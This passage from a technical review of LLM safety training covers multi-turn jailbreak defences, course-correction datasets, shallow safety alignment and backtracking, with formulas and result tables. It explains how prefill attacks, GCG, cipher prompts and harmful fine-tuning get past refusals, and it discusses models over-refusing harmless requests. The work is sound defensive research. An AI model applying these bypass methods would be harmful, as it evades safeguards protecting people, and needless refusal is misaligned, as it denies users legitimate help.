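Miah and colleagues come closest to training early intervention directly, because TRACE has a separate label for each prefix of a conversation (the dialogue up to a given user message). Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or an appeal to authority. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and the best case for a harmful one, rates how plausible each is, and chooses the risk score that determines its action (ALLOW, CAUTION or DECLINE).

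Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the training data, which includes 4,000 adversarial conversations and 2,400 ordinary ones. Miah and colleagues also took 600 sensitive but harmless requests and wrote up to three earlier turns escalating towards each. These conversations resemble the frightened user's, which also becomes more sensitive without becoming malicious.

After SFT, the model goes through reinforcement learning based on GRPO, a method that samples several replies to the same input and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

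$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{score}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cue}}$$

$R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 for the correct risk score, −0.2 for a score one point too high, −0.4 for one point too low, and −1 for anything further off. $R_{\text{consistency}}$ depends mostly on whether the reply suits the correct action, and slightly on whether the model's chosen action matches the risk score it gave. $R_{\text{cue}}$ rewards finding the right signs of manipulation. Training then compares each part of the reward with its average over the sampled replies.

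Suppose the label at turn three of the phone conversation is 3, or CAUTION. The table gives the reward for three possible replies, leaving out the part for signs of manipulation. In each case, the model's action matches its own score, and the narrow answer is long enough to avoid a penalty for brevity.

| Reply at turn three | Risk score chosen | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{consistency}}$ | Weighted sum |
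|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, harmless answer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.36 |
| Overtly harmful help | 2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.42 |

A flat refusal at this turn scores almost as low as harmful help, so TRACE is a good example of stepping in without refusing, at least in the reinforcement-learning stage. At a turn marked ALLOW, a flat refusal also earns the lowest score for the reply itself, which discourages refusals during the harmless openings of harmful conversations.

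Training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate (ASR) across seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. Two of the seven attacks were absent from the training data, and the model's ASR on those was about 20%. It fully answered 93.3% of the prompts in two over-refusal tests, about the same as before training. The same training method reduced Qwen3-8B's ASR from 77% to 13.8%.

These are very good results, but the labels on each prefix may explain only part of them. The comparison with X-Guard, the defence from Rahman and colleagues, gives some indication of how much the labels matter, because X-Guard was trained by SFT on late refusals. Its average ASR was 44.4%, compared with 29% for TRACE after SFT alone. More than half of that gap comes from a single attack, ICON, which TRACE had seen in training, and X-Guard did better against two of the other six. TRACE also reasons before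 it answers, so the timing of the labels is only one of several differences between the two.

The trained model seems to become more cautious gradually. Under attack, it chose ALLOW on 97% of first turns and DECLINE on 76% of seventh turns. It also wrote more reasoning when it chose CAUTION under attack, using 640 tokens per turn compared with about 250 in benign conversations.

### More weight where the model wavers

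A model that reads both images and text faces the same problem, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, try to find the important turns without labelling them. They built 11,270 dialogues with images and then trained models with a reward called TAD-Align. For every turn, the training procedure samples eight replies, and a judge model scores each from −3 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness. Turns on which the safety scores vary widely count for more:

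$$U_t = \text{Var}_t \cdot e^{-\bar{s}_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{U_t}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}, \qquad r = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(0.1\,h_t + s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ and $h_t$ are the safety and helpfulness scores at turn $t$, and $\bar{s}_t$ and $\text{Var}_t$ are the mean and variance of the safety score over the eight replies. The weight $\alpha_t$ sets how much turn $t$ counts in the total reward $r$.

Suppose that at turn three of a four-turn conversation, four of the eight replies score 1 for safety and four score −1. The average is 0 and the variance is 1, so $U_3 = 1$. If the replies within each of the other turns all have the same score, $U$ is 0 for those turns. Turn three then gets about 48% of the weight and each of the others gets about 17%, so the ambiguous turn counts most without anyone having to decide where intent appears.

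But the same calculation misses turns at which the model is *reliably* harmful. If all eight replies at turn four score −3, the variance is 0, so $U_4$ is also 0. Zhu and colleagues argue that the exponential term handles this case, but that term is multiplied by the variance, so it has no effect when the variance is exactly 0.

The judge's instructions favour refusals that explain the danger and guide the user elsewhere. These can score up to 3 for safety, while a bare refusal scores 0. This scoring should produce better replies to the fourth message than a stock refusal. It could also produce needless warnings at turn one, because all the positive safety scores describe replies that reason about harm or discourage it. It is unclear how a plain explanation of location sharing would score. Full marks for helpfulness add only 0.3 to the score for a turn, which is less than one extra safety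 point adds.

On a test of eight-turn dialogues, TAD-Align lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 48.9% to 28.1%. Weighting every turn equally lowered it to 29.5%, so TAD-Align's weighting had little effect on attacks. It had a much larger effect on helpfulness. A judge preferred the TAD-Align model to the original for helpfulness in 63% of decided comparisons, but preferred the equal-weight model to the original in only 27%. A third version, which based its reward on the least safe turn, cut the attack success rate to 10.4% and was preferred to the original for helpfulness in 52% of decided comparisons. That version looks better than TAD-Align if the aim is to prevent even one bad answer.

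The four methods would treat turn three of the phone conversation quite differently, assuming that it isn't the last turn.

| Method | Training signal at turn three | Reply it favours there |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Only if the search finds the exchange risky | One that stresses safety, whether it answers, redirects or refuses |
| *ShallowDefend* | None | None |
| Miah and colleagues | A label for that turn, probably CAUTION | A narrower answer |
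| Zhu and colleagues | Stronger if the sampled replies differ in safety | A redirection with reasons |

None of the four specifically trains the model to ask a question, even though that may inconvenience an innocent user least. The CAUTION reward comes closest because it gives some credit to any harmless reply on the topic. But it also penalises replies much shorter than the reference answer, which discourages one-line questions.

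### The hindsight objection

The first question in the phone conversation came from a stalker, but this is clear only after reading to the end. A label that depends on the ending therefore trains the model to act on information that isn't available at the first turn.

The stalker's conversation and the frightened user's open identically. If a reward scored the first turn against a label for the whole conversation, and the stalker's conversation appeared slightly more often in the data, the model would earn the most reward by always refusing that opening, even when it came from the frightened user. Its behaviour would depend on the mix of conversations the researchers chose, and real users are presumably malicious far less often than the users in that mix.

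*ShallowDefend* avoids this problem in the opening turns by leaving them out of the reward. The researchers reason that these turns are innocuous and that the attack culminates in the final one. This justifies leaving out the first turn but is less convincing for the last, because they also describe multi-turn attacks as succeeding without an overtly harmful query. If so, even the last message may look innocent, and the REFUSE label again depends on a seed that the model never saw. The benign conversations match the harmful ones in form and length, but they come from a general chat collection. A model could do well on such data by refusing anything that sounds sensitive, which would fit the high over-refusal on XSB.

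The objection applies more strongly to MUSE-D. Its instructions for rewriting an intermediate reply reveal the attacker's goal, as those for XGuard-Train's refusals did, but MUSE-D can rewrite a reply as early as turn one. The risk ratio doesn't solve this, because it also depends on what happens later. If the model gives in at the end of most conversations, nearly every opening will have a high ratio, including openings that anyone might write.

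TRACE has the best answer. Each label applies to a prefix, and the model must consider an innocent reading before scoring it. If the annotator judged the prefix without being told the attack's goal, the label can't depend on the ending. The 97% ALLOW rate at first turns suggests that the model learned to wait for evidence. The over-refusal tests are less informative here because they use single prompts. They show that the model can answer an isolated sensitive question, but the frightened user asks five related questions in a row, and a method that looks for escalation is most likely to go wrong on a sequence like that.

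Hindsight can justify some caution toward an opening that often leads to harm, even if a particular user is innocent, as long as the caution is mild and the data reflects how often the opening really leads to harm. An instruction to add a sentence about consent at turn one could meet these conditions. A refusal would be too strong, because the frightened user would lose an answer that the stalker can find on a help page.

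### When the attacker follows a script

*ShallowDefend* uses fixed scripts for the attacker's messages in both training and testing. If the model refuses at turn three, the fourth message arrives as though it had answered, whereas a real user might explain the situation or give up. This is a particular problem for early intervention, because much of the point of stepping in at turn three is to change what happens at turn four. The paper acknowledges attackers who adapt as an open limitation.

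Miah and colleagues tested with attack programs that respond to the defence, and they also measured the effort per successful attack. Compared with the original model, this effort rose between 3.1-fold and 122-fold across the seven attacks. Much of the rise comes from the fall in ASR, since the measure divides the average effort by the ASR. For the attack with the 3.1-fold rise, the lower ASR alone accounts for a factor of 2.5.

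Their training still uses stored conversations. The model learns to write the next reply to a history that another model helped create, and the example ends there. MUSE-D's preference pairs have the same limitation. A model can learn from such data to ask the user at turn three whose phone they mean, but it gets no practice handling the answer.

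## Learning to correct course within a reply from synthetic preferences

A model trained to step in early can miss the signs of escalation, and one trained to refuse at the harmful turn can still comply. Either model then needs to stop partway through a harmful answer, which many models fail to do. A common explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" may have learned little about what to do after opening with "Sure".

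*Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces C2-Eval, a test of this ability, and C2-Syn, a large set of preference pairs for teaching it. Each item in both is one request and one reply, not a conversation. In the phone example, the user would send turn four with nothing before it. The results therefore don't directly show what a model does when the harmful text is in an earlier turn.

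### Testing whether a model stops

C2-Eval consists of 500 harmful requests, each with a harmful reply of more than 80 tokens. They come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. The test puts the first $k$ tokens of the harmful reply at the start of the model's own turn. The model continues this text, called a *prefill*, as if it had written it. The method requires control over the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, so Xu and colleagues tested only open models.

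The prefill is 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80 tokens long. For each length, the model writes 20 continuations of at most 32 tokens, and GPT-4o judges whether each one corrects course. If $c_k(r,h)$ is the number of continuations that do so for request $r$ and harmful reply $h$, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of 500 pairs, the scores are

$$\text{Corr}@k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{(r,h)\in\mathcal{B}}\frac{c_k(r,h)}{20}, \qquad \text{Corr}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\text{Corr}@(10i)$$

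If 15 of the 20 continuations correct course after ten harmful tokens, that request contributes 0.75 to Corr@10. The mean covers 80,000 continuations per model. The table gives both scores as percentages for ten open models available in mid-2024.

| Model | Corr@10 | Corr mean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 96.35 | 96.31 |
| Phi-3 Small 7B | 95.40 | 89.15 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.40 | 85.47 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 66.60 | 61.63 |
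| ChatGLM4 9B | 55.55 | 38.91 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 31.00 | 21.40 |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.40 | 18.15 |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 15.95 | 15.14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 12.60 | 13.02 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 21.00 | 10.26 |

Models vary widely in how often they correct course, and size doesn't explain the variation. Qwen2 7B does so more than four times as often as Qwen2 72B, which is ten times larger. The paper doesn't explain this gap. Differences in safety training seem the most likely cause, but the gap could also reflect how each model responds to text it didn't write.

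That second possibility is a weakness of the test. The harmful replies come from Llama models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the results more the further a tested model's style is from Llama's. They suggest first using a jailbreak to collect harmful replies from each tested model, but they didn't do this because they wanted to keep the benchmark ready to use. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) documents models breaking off from prefilled text with a "wait", or disowning it. In one case, a model cited missing spaces after punctuation as a sign that someone had inserted the text. A model that stops because it recognizes inserted text may not stop when it wrote the harmful opening itself.

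The judge, GPT-4o, also adds some uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and found a false positive rate of 14.6% and a false negative rate of 15.4%. If those rates held for every model, no model could score above 84.6% or below 14.6%, yet five of the ten means fall outside that range. The judge must therefore be more accurate on some models than on others, and a difference of a point or two between scores means very little.

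The scores are also hard to interpret because C2-Eval counts corrections that come too late to prevent harm. Some models find it harder to correct themselves as the prefilled harmful opening gets longer, but the scores for Llama2-Chat and Vicuna dip and then rise again. The researchers found that the share of corrections made before the model had finished the harmful answer fell almost steadily as the prefill grew. In one example that C2-Eval counts as a correction, the model explains how to commit a theft and then warns that theft is illegal.

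### Building one item of C2-Syn

C2-Syn starts from 50,000 other request-and-reply pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each one, a program builds a set of replies in five steps:

1. It lists the punctuation marks in the harmful reply and cuts the reply at roughly one fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the way through the list. This gives four harmful openings that end at natural breaks.
2. It adds a corrective phrase to each opening, such as "However, I cannot provide", chosen at random from a list of sixteen.
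3. Llama2-Chat 7B, which usually refuses harmful requests, continues from the phrase and so completes the correction.
4. Llama2-Chat also answers the original request with no harmful opening, which supplies a fully safe reply.
5. The program ranks the six replies.

The ranking follows from how the program made the replies, so nobody has to label them:

$$\text{safe} \succ \text{cut 1} \succ \text{cut 2} \succ \text{cut 3} \succ \text{cut 4} \succ \text{never corrected}$$

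A fully safe reply is best, any correction is better than none, and an earlier correction is better than a later one. The six replies to each request form $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs, so 50,000 requests give 750,000 pairs.

The corrective phrase is needed because Llama2-Chat often fails to correct course unprompted, as its score of 61.63 shows. Three of the researchers read 200 of the finished replies and judged the correction effective in 98% of them. The phrase is chosen at random to stop a model from learning one stock formula, but all sixteen phrases begin with "But" or "However", so the corrections open with less variety than the list suggests.

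The requests are chosen less carefully. The filter keeps questions that contain "how" or "what" and have at least one long unsafe reply, which doesn't guarantee that the question itself is harmful. One example in the paper is a question about how to end a pregnancy without the father knowing, which many people could have lawful and urgent reasons to ask. The paper presents it as a failed correction without questioning whether the request belonged in the data. Ranking a refusal highest for a question like this would teach the model to over-refuse.

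### Why a shared harmful opening cancels

When DPO compares a reply corrected at cut 1 with one that never corrects, both begin with the same harmful text. The loss therefore doesn't directly make the model more likely to write that text, even though the preferred reply contains it.

Call the shared opening $o$, the ending with the correction $a$ and the other ending $b$. A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its ratio $\rho$ from the DPO loss splits into a factor for the opening and a factor for the ending. The difference inside the DPO loss becomes

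$$\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l) = \big[\log\rho(o)+\log\rho(a\mid o)\big]-\big[\log\rho(o)+\log\rho(b\mid o)\big] = \log\rho(a\mid o)-\log\rho(b\mid o)$$

The shared opening cancels out of the loss, so the loss is exactly what it would be if the harmful text were part of the prompt and the model only had to choose between stopping and going on. The model therefore learns from the pair to change course at the point where the replies diverge. In SFT, a trainer would need a loss mask to keep the harmful text from becoming a target, but here the subtraction removes it automatically.

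*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) similarly argues that training on a pair of reasoning traces raises probabilities precisely where the two traces differ. That's slightly too strong. Once the traces diverge, even identical words follow different text, so the model assigns them different probabilities and their effects on the update no longer cancel.

Despite the cancellation, training can still affect the harmful opening indirectly, because the same parameters produce every token. A change to the ending can make the opening more or less likely.

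Grouping the 15 pairs by their preferred reply shows how much training each decision receives.

| Preferred reply | Pairs per request | Pairs in C2-Syn | Where the two replies diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 5 | 250,000 | Usually at the first word |
| Corrected at cut 1 | 4 | 200,000 | Cut 1 |
| Corrected at cut 2 | 3 | 150,000 | Cut 2 |
| Corrected at cut 3 | 2 | 100,000 | Cut 3 |
| Corrected at cut 4 | 1 | 50,000 | Cut 4 |

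The five pairs in the top row teach the model to refuse at once. Their preferred reply contains no harmful text, so the two replies share no harmful opening that would cancel in the loss. Training therefore makes the refusal more likely and the harmful opening less likely, as in ordinary refusal training. Without these pairs, the model would learn from the other ten that stopping is better than continuing, but not whether to start. Because the five pairs make up a third of the dataset, any improvement after training could come from them.

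The ranking also penalizes late corrections. The reply corrected at cut 4 is preferred in one pair and rejected in four. Whenever it's rejected, the loss makes its ending less likely, including the correction. At the start of training, when all pairs carry equal weight, the net effect is to make that correction less likely. The balance shifts later, as pairs that the model already ranks correctly lose weight. But DPO only trains the likelihood of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so the late correction and the uncorrected ending can still both become less likely.

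How quickly a pair loses weight matters too. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, show that the size of a DPO update is proportional to

$$w = \frac{\rho(y_l)^\beta}{\rho(y_w)^\beta+\rho(y_l)^\beta}$$

which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the preferred reply pulls ahead. Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. Suppose training has made the correction four times as likely as under the reference model and the harmful ending half as likely. Then $w$ is $0.5/4.5$, or about 0.11. If the correction started out with a probability of 1%, it has only reached 4%, yet the push towards it has already lost more than three quarters of its strength. Zhao and colleagues respond by training the refusal directly after a harmful opening, a form of supervised recovery example in which the push doesn't depend on how far ahead the refusal is.

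### Results on two models

Xu and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B on C2-Syn for three epochs, then tested both on C2-Eval and against four jailbreak methods. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, usually to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. AutoDAN evolves long prompts that disguise the request, and CipherChat writes it in cipher. Each cell shows the figures before and after training, and the attack rows give the ASR in per cent.

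| Measure | Llama2-Chat 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Corr@10 | 66.60 → 90.85 | 85.40 → 89.42 |
| Corr mean | 61.63 → 83.49 | 85.47 → 86.90 |
| GCG | 70.95 → 38.57 | 66.67 → 46.00 |
| PAIR | 10 → 8 | 26 → 25 |
| AutoDAN | 54 → 52 | 98 → 97 |
| CipherChat | 75 → 50 | 50 → 25 |

Llama2-Chat clearly learned to stop more often. Its average stopping rate over the seven longer prefills rose from about 61% to 82%, nearly as large a gain as at ten tokens, so the harsh treatment of late corrections did no visible damage within the first 80 tokens. C2-Eval doesn't test beyond that point, where the later cuts in longer replies fall. The test requests also come from the same filtered pool as the training requests, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.

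For Qwen2, the mean rose by only 1.43 points, too little to count as evidence given the judge's errors. Qwen2 had less room to improve, since it scored higher before training than Llama2-Chat did after. The corrections in C2-Syn were also in Llama2-Chat's style, which may have helped that model more. The researchers conclude that the dataset transfers to models unlike the one that generated it. Support for this comes mainly from the GCG result, and very little from C2-Eval.

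GCG's success fell sharply on both models, and it makes sense that recovery would help against an attack that forces an agreeable opening. The paper reports using 100 requests for this attack, but 70.95% can't be a share of 100 yes-or-no outcomes, so the number of trials is unclear. Training changed almost nothing against PAIR and AutoDAN. Both attacks disguise the request, and a model that doesn't recognise a request as harmful probably won't recognise its own answer as harmful either. The CipherChat figures are all multiples of 25, which would fit a test with as few as four prompts, so those gains might amount to one prompt per model.

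Xu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that better course-correction directly improves resistance to attacks, but the Qwen2 figures fit this poorly. Before training, Qwen2 already corrected course 85% of the time on C2-Eval, yet GCG succeeded two thirds of the time and AutoDAN almost always. After training, Qwen2 corrected course about as often as before, but GCG's success rate fell by more than 20 percentage points. Something other than course-correction probably caused much of that fall.

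An obvious possible cause is the 250,000 pairs that prefer a fully safe reply. Two sample replies in the paper break off after an agreeable start, as the method intends, but the four from the trained Llama2-Chat, one for each attack, all refuse from the first sentence. These examples are too few to settle the matter. Training one model on the five refusal pairs and another on the ten recovery pairs would help considerably, but the researchers didn't run that comparison.

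After training, Llama2-Chat assigned higher probability to words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "however" as the next token following harmful openings of various lengths, especially openings longer than 30 tokens. This is more direct evidence that the model learned to change course within a reply, because getting better at refusing from the first word wouldn't by itself cause this increase. However, about half of the corrective phrases in the training data begin with "however", so some of the increase may just reflect how common that word is in the dataset.

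The paper reports that general ability declined by less than 1%, and most of its scores barely change. But Qwen2's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of multi-turn chat, fell from 8.41 to 7.95, a drop of 5.5%. Llama2-Chat's score rose from 6.27 to 6.93, so the test may be noisy. The drop still deserves more attention than the paper gives it, especially from anyone who hopes to use this data on conversations, because MT-Bench is the only multi-turn benchmark in the set.

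A larger omission is that the paper doesn't test for over-refusal. C2-Syn has no pairs in which the preferred reply is a complete, helpful answer to an innocent request, so a model could learn to break off whenever its own reply touches a sensitive subject. The frightened user in the phone example might then receive half an explanation of how to stop the phone from revealing its location, followed by "However, I cannot provide". In some ways that's worse than a refusal, because the user may act on incomplete instructions.

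### A retest with weaker results

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *ERPO*, trained two models on C2-Syn as a baseline for their own method. They tested the models with GCG and with attacks that prefill an agreeable opening, which is close to the situation C2-Syn is meant to prepare a model for. The figures are ASRs in per cent before and after training, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Attack and request set | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
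|---|---|---|
| Prefill, AdvBench | 61.92 → 59.62 | 90.38 → 72.12 |
| Prefill, HarmBench | 57.50 → 56.25 | 63.75 → 61.25 |
| Prefill, StrongREJECT | 79.42 → 56.23 | 88.82 → 77.64 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 8.00 → 16.00 | 36.00 → 38.00 |
| GCG, HarmBench | 30.00 → 22.50 | 45.00 → 45.00 |
| GCG, StrongREJECT | 18.33 → 11.67 | 41.67 → 45.00 |

The prefill attacks still succeeded more than half the time in every case. On Qwen2, the large gain against GCG disappeared altogether.

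Feng and colleagues did not faithfully replicate the original training setup. They trained for one epoch instead of three, set $\beta$ to 0.2 instead of 1, used batches of 8 instead of 256, and trained only a small set of added parameters. They used the same settings as for their other DPO baselines and had no particular reason to tune a competing method. Lighter training may well account for much of the difference. Even so, if the dataset works only under one training setup, it is less useful than the original results suggest.

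Before training, Llama3-Instruct 8B had the highest C2-Eval score, with a mean of 96.31, yet the same model gave a harmful answer 58% to 79% of the time when its reply began with a prefilled opening. The two tests use different openings and measure different things. C2-Eval checks whether a correction appears within 32 tokens, so a model can pass by giving a warning and then resuming the harmful answer. Feng and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the reply was harmful, which is more relevant to choosing a training target.

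Their retest also gives the best available hint about over-refusal. On XSTest, they combined refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones into a single score. Training on C2-Syn raised it from 88.5 to 94 for Llama3 and from 89 to 89.5 for Qwen2, while ordinary DPO on standard safety data cut Qwen2's score to 53. This is mildly encouraging for C2-Syn, but over-refusal can rise even when the combined score improves, and training that barely changes a model's resistance to attack would probably have little effect on its other behavior either. MT-Bench scores, this time on a hundred-point scale, fell again, from 83.3 to 76.6 for Llama3 and from 83.0 to 82.1 for Qwen2.

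The concern about DPO and over-refusal extends beyond this dataset. *Suan* (2026) finds that standard methods like DPO frequently cause over-refusal and loss of ability. The paper proposes a replacement for the DPO loss and tests it on eight models, but it leaves robustness to jailbreaks for future work, so it doesn't show whether the replacement would preserve C2-Syn's gains against attacks.

### From harmful replies to harmful reasoning

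Later work has largely moved the correction earlier, into the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This is appealing because a model that catches its mistake there may not have shown the user any harmful text yet.

Feng and colleagues use a shorter version of the C2-Syn ranking for this. Sound reasoning followed by a safe reply comes first, reasoning that starts badly and then recovers comes second, and bad reasoning followed by a harmful reply comes last. The second and third share their flawed opening, so it cancels in the same way. In *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, Zhang and colleagues take a reasoning step that moves towards compliance, replace it with a safety trigger, and build preference pairs from the result. The trigger resembles the corrective phrase in C2-Syn, but it goes where the reasoning starts to go wrong instead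 of at fixed fractions of a reply. They report that harmfulness is over 30% lower, in relative terms, than with other training methods, while performance on reasoning tasks stays high.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Its method, RECAP, prefills the model's reasoning with a flawed argument and rewards a good outcome. The model has to correct the reasoning itself, whereas in C2-Syn it learns from corrections that Llama2-Chat wrote. RECAP also mixes in ordinary prompts, and the model has to recover from flawed arguments to give helpful replies as well as safe ones, so needless refusal isn't a reliable way to earn the reward. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks and less over-refusal, and says the gains persist under repeated attempts to override the model's reasoning.

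## Training on recovery examples that begin with harmful text

C2-Syn teaches a model to change course by ranking whole replies. A recovery example is more direct because the trainer computes the loss only on a refusal that follows harmful text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed such examples in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* to remedy *shallow safety alignment*, their term for safety training that changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply.

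### How a few tokens can make a model look safe

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see how much such openings matter, Qi and colleagues prefilled similar phrases at the start of replies from the model's base version, which has had no safety training. Without a prefill, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same prefill reduced the rate for the base version of Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

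Ordinary text contains plenty of sentences that start with "I cannot" and go on to decline something, so a base model continues the phrase in the same way. Safety training can therefore get most of its apparent benefit by making those opening words likely. Write $x$ for a request and $h$ for a harmful reply with first token $h_1$. The probability of the harmful reply is

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

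If training drives the first factor to 0, the product is 0 even if the second factor is still 1. The model will then look safe to a tester who sends the request and reads the reply, but an attacker who supplies $h_1$ will get the rest of the harmful answer.

Real models show a milder version of this pattern. Qi and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions, to measure how much the chat and base models' next-token probabilities differed at each position in a harmful answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat give harmful answers 42% of the time.

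The usual training data do little to correct this. People who write model replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely rewards or penalizes what comes after one. Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning can undo safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

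### The augmentation

Each safety example is a triple $(x, h, r)$ of a harmful request, a harmful response and a refusal. The trainer keeps the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response, written $h_{\le k}$, and puts the refusal straight after them. Training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

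The second term covers benign requests $x'$ from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The replies $y'$ come from Llama-2-7B-Chat before the extra training, so this term trains the model to keep its old behaviour on ordinary requests.

Half the time $k$ is 0, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise $k$ is a random whole number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.2 by drawing 16 safety examples and 64 benign ones for each update. On average, a batch is 80% benign answers, 10% ordinary refusals and 10% recoveries.

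The training set has just 256 triples. The original chat model wrote the refusals, and a copy whose safety training the researchers had removed wrote the harmful responses. Ten passes through the triples take 160 updates.

Suppose the request is turn four of the phone conversation, sent on its own, and the harmful response begins "Sure, here is how". If the random draw gives $k = 4$, the example contains the tokens below. The probabilities are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

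| Position | Token | Loss mask | Probability before training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| 2 | , | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| 3 | here | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| 4 | is | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| 5 | I | 1 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 6 | cannot | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 7 | help | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 8 | with | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 9 | that | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Nearly four fifths of the loss falls on the word "I", because switching to a refusal is unlikely, but the rest of the refusal is likely once it has begun. The example therefore mostly trains the model to make the switch. Masking the first four tokens keeps the example from also training the model to produce "Sure, here is".

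"Sure, here is I cannot help with that" isn't grammatical, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are incoherent. They see this as part of the examples' purpose, since neither human writers nor the model would be likely to produce such text. C2-Syn's corrections start at natural breaks, so they would at least read better to a user.

### What 256 examples achieved

The figures are attack success rates (ASR), in per cent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the decoding attack, the attacker samples replies under many randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are both sets of harmful requests.

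| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Decoding, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Decoding, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

These improvements are large for so little data. The prefilled test answers came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the model had to recover from text in a different style from its training examples. But the longest test prefill was 40 tokens, and training had covered prefills of up to 100.

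Because the comparison is with the original model, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the recovery examples and how much from the extra ordinary refusals. The recovery examples are the obvious explanation for the gains against prefill attacks, because an ordinary refusal doesn't train the model on what to do after a harmful opening. Under GCG and the decoding attack, the model writes its own opening, so more practice at refusing from the first word could account for part of those gains.

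The extra training seems to reduce general usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a judge preferred the chat model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the extra training and 49.5% after. The augmented model also stayed somewhat safer after later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue summaries, its ASR was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, its ASR was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original, so an attacker with access to the weights can still undo most of the benefit.

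Every recovery in this dataset ends in a refusal, so the model gets no practice at recovering from a *needless* refusal. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows RECAP in covering both kinds of recovery. Half its training data begins with misleading reasoning, which is unsafe when the request is harmful and overcautious when it is benign. However, the researchers generate the training and test prefills in the same way, which makes their test of recovery fairly easy.

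### Discarding the harmful text

A model that recovers after 40 tokens has still shown the user 40 tokens of a harmful answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) avoid this by adding a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the surrounding software discards the partial reply before it and returns only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new reply.

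The SFT stage closely resembles training on the recovery examples above. The method cuts an unsafe response at random points until a safety classifier labels the opening unsafe. The model then trains on that opening followed by the reset token and a safe reply, with no loss on the opening. It also trains on the safe reply without the unsafe opening.

A DPO stage follows, with two kinds of preference pair:

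- An unsafe opening, a reset and a safe reply beat the same unsafe response continued to the end.
- A safe reply beats one that starts safely, resets needlessly and then turns unsafe.

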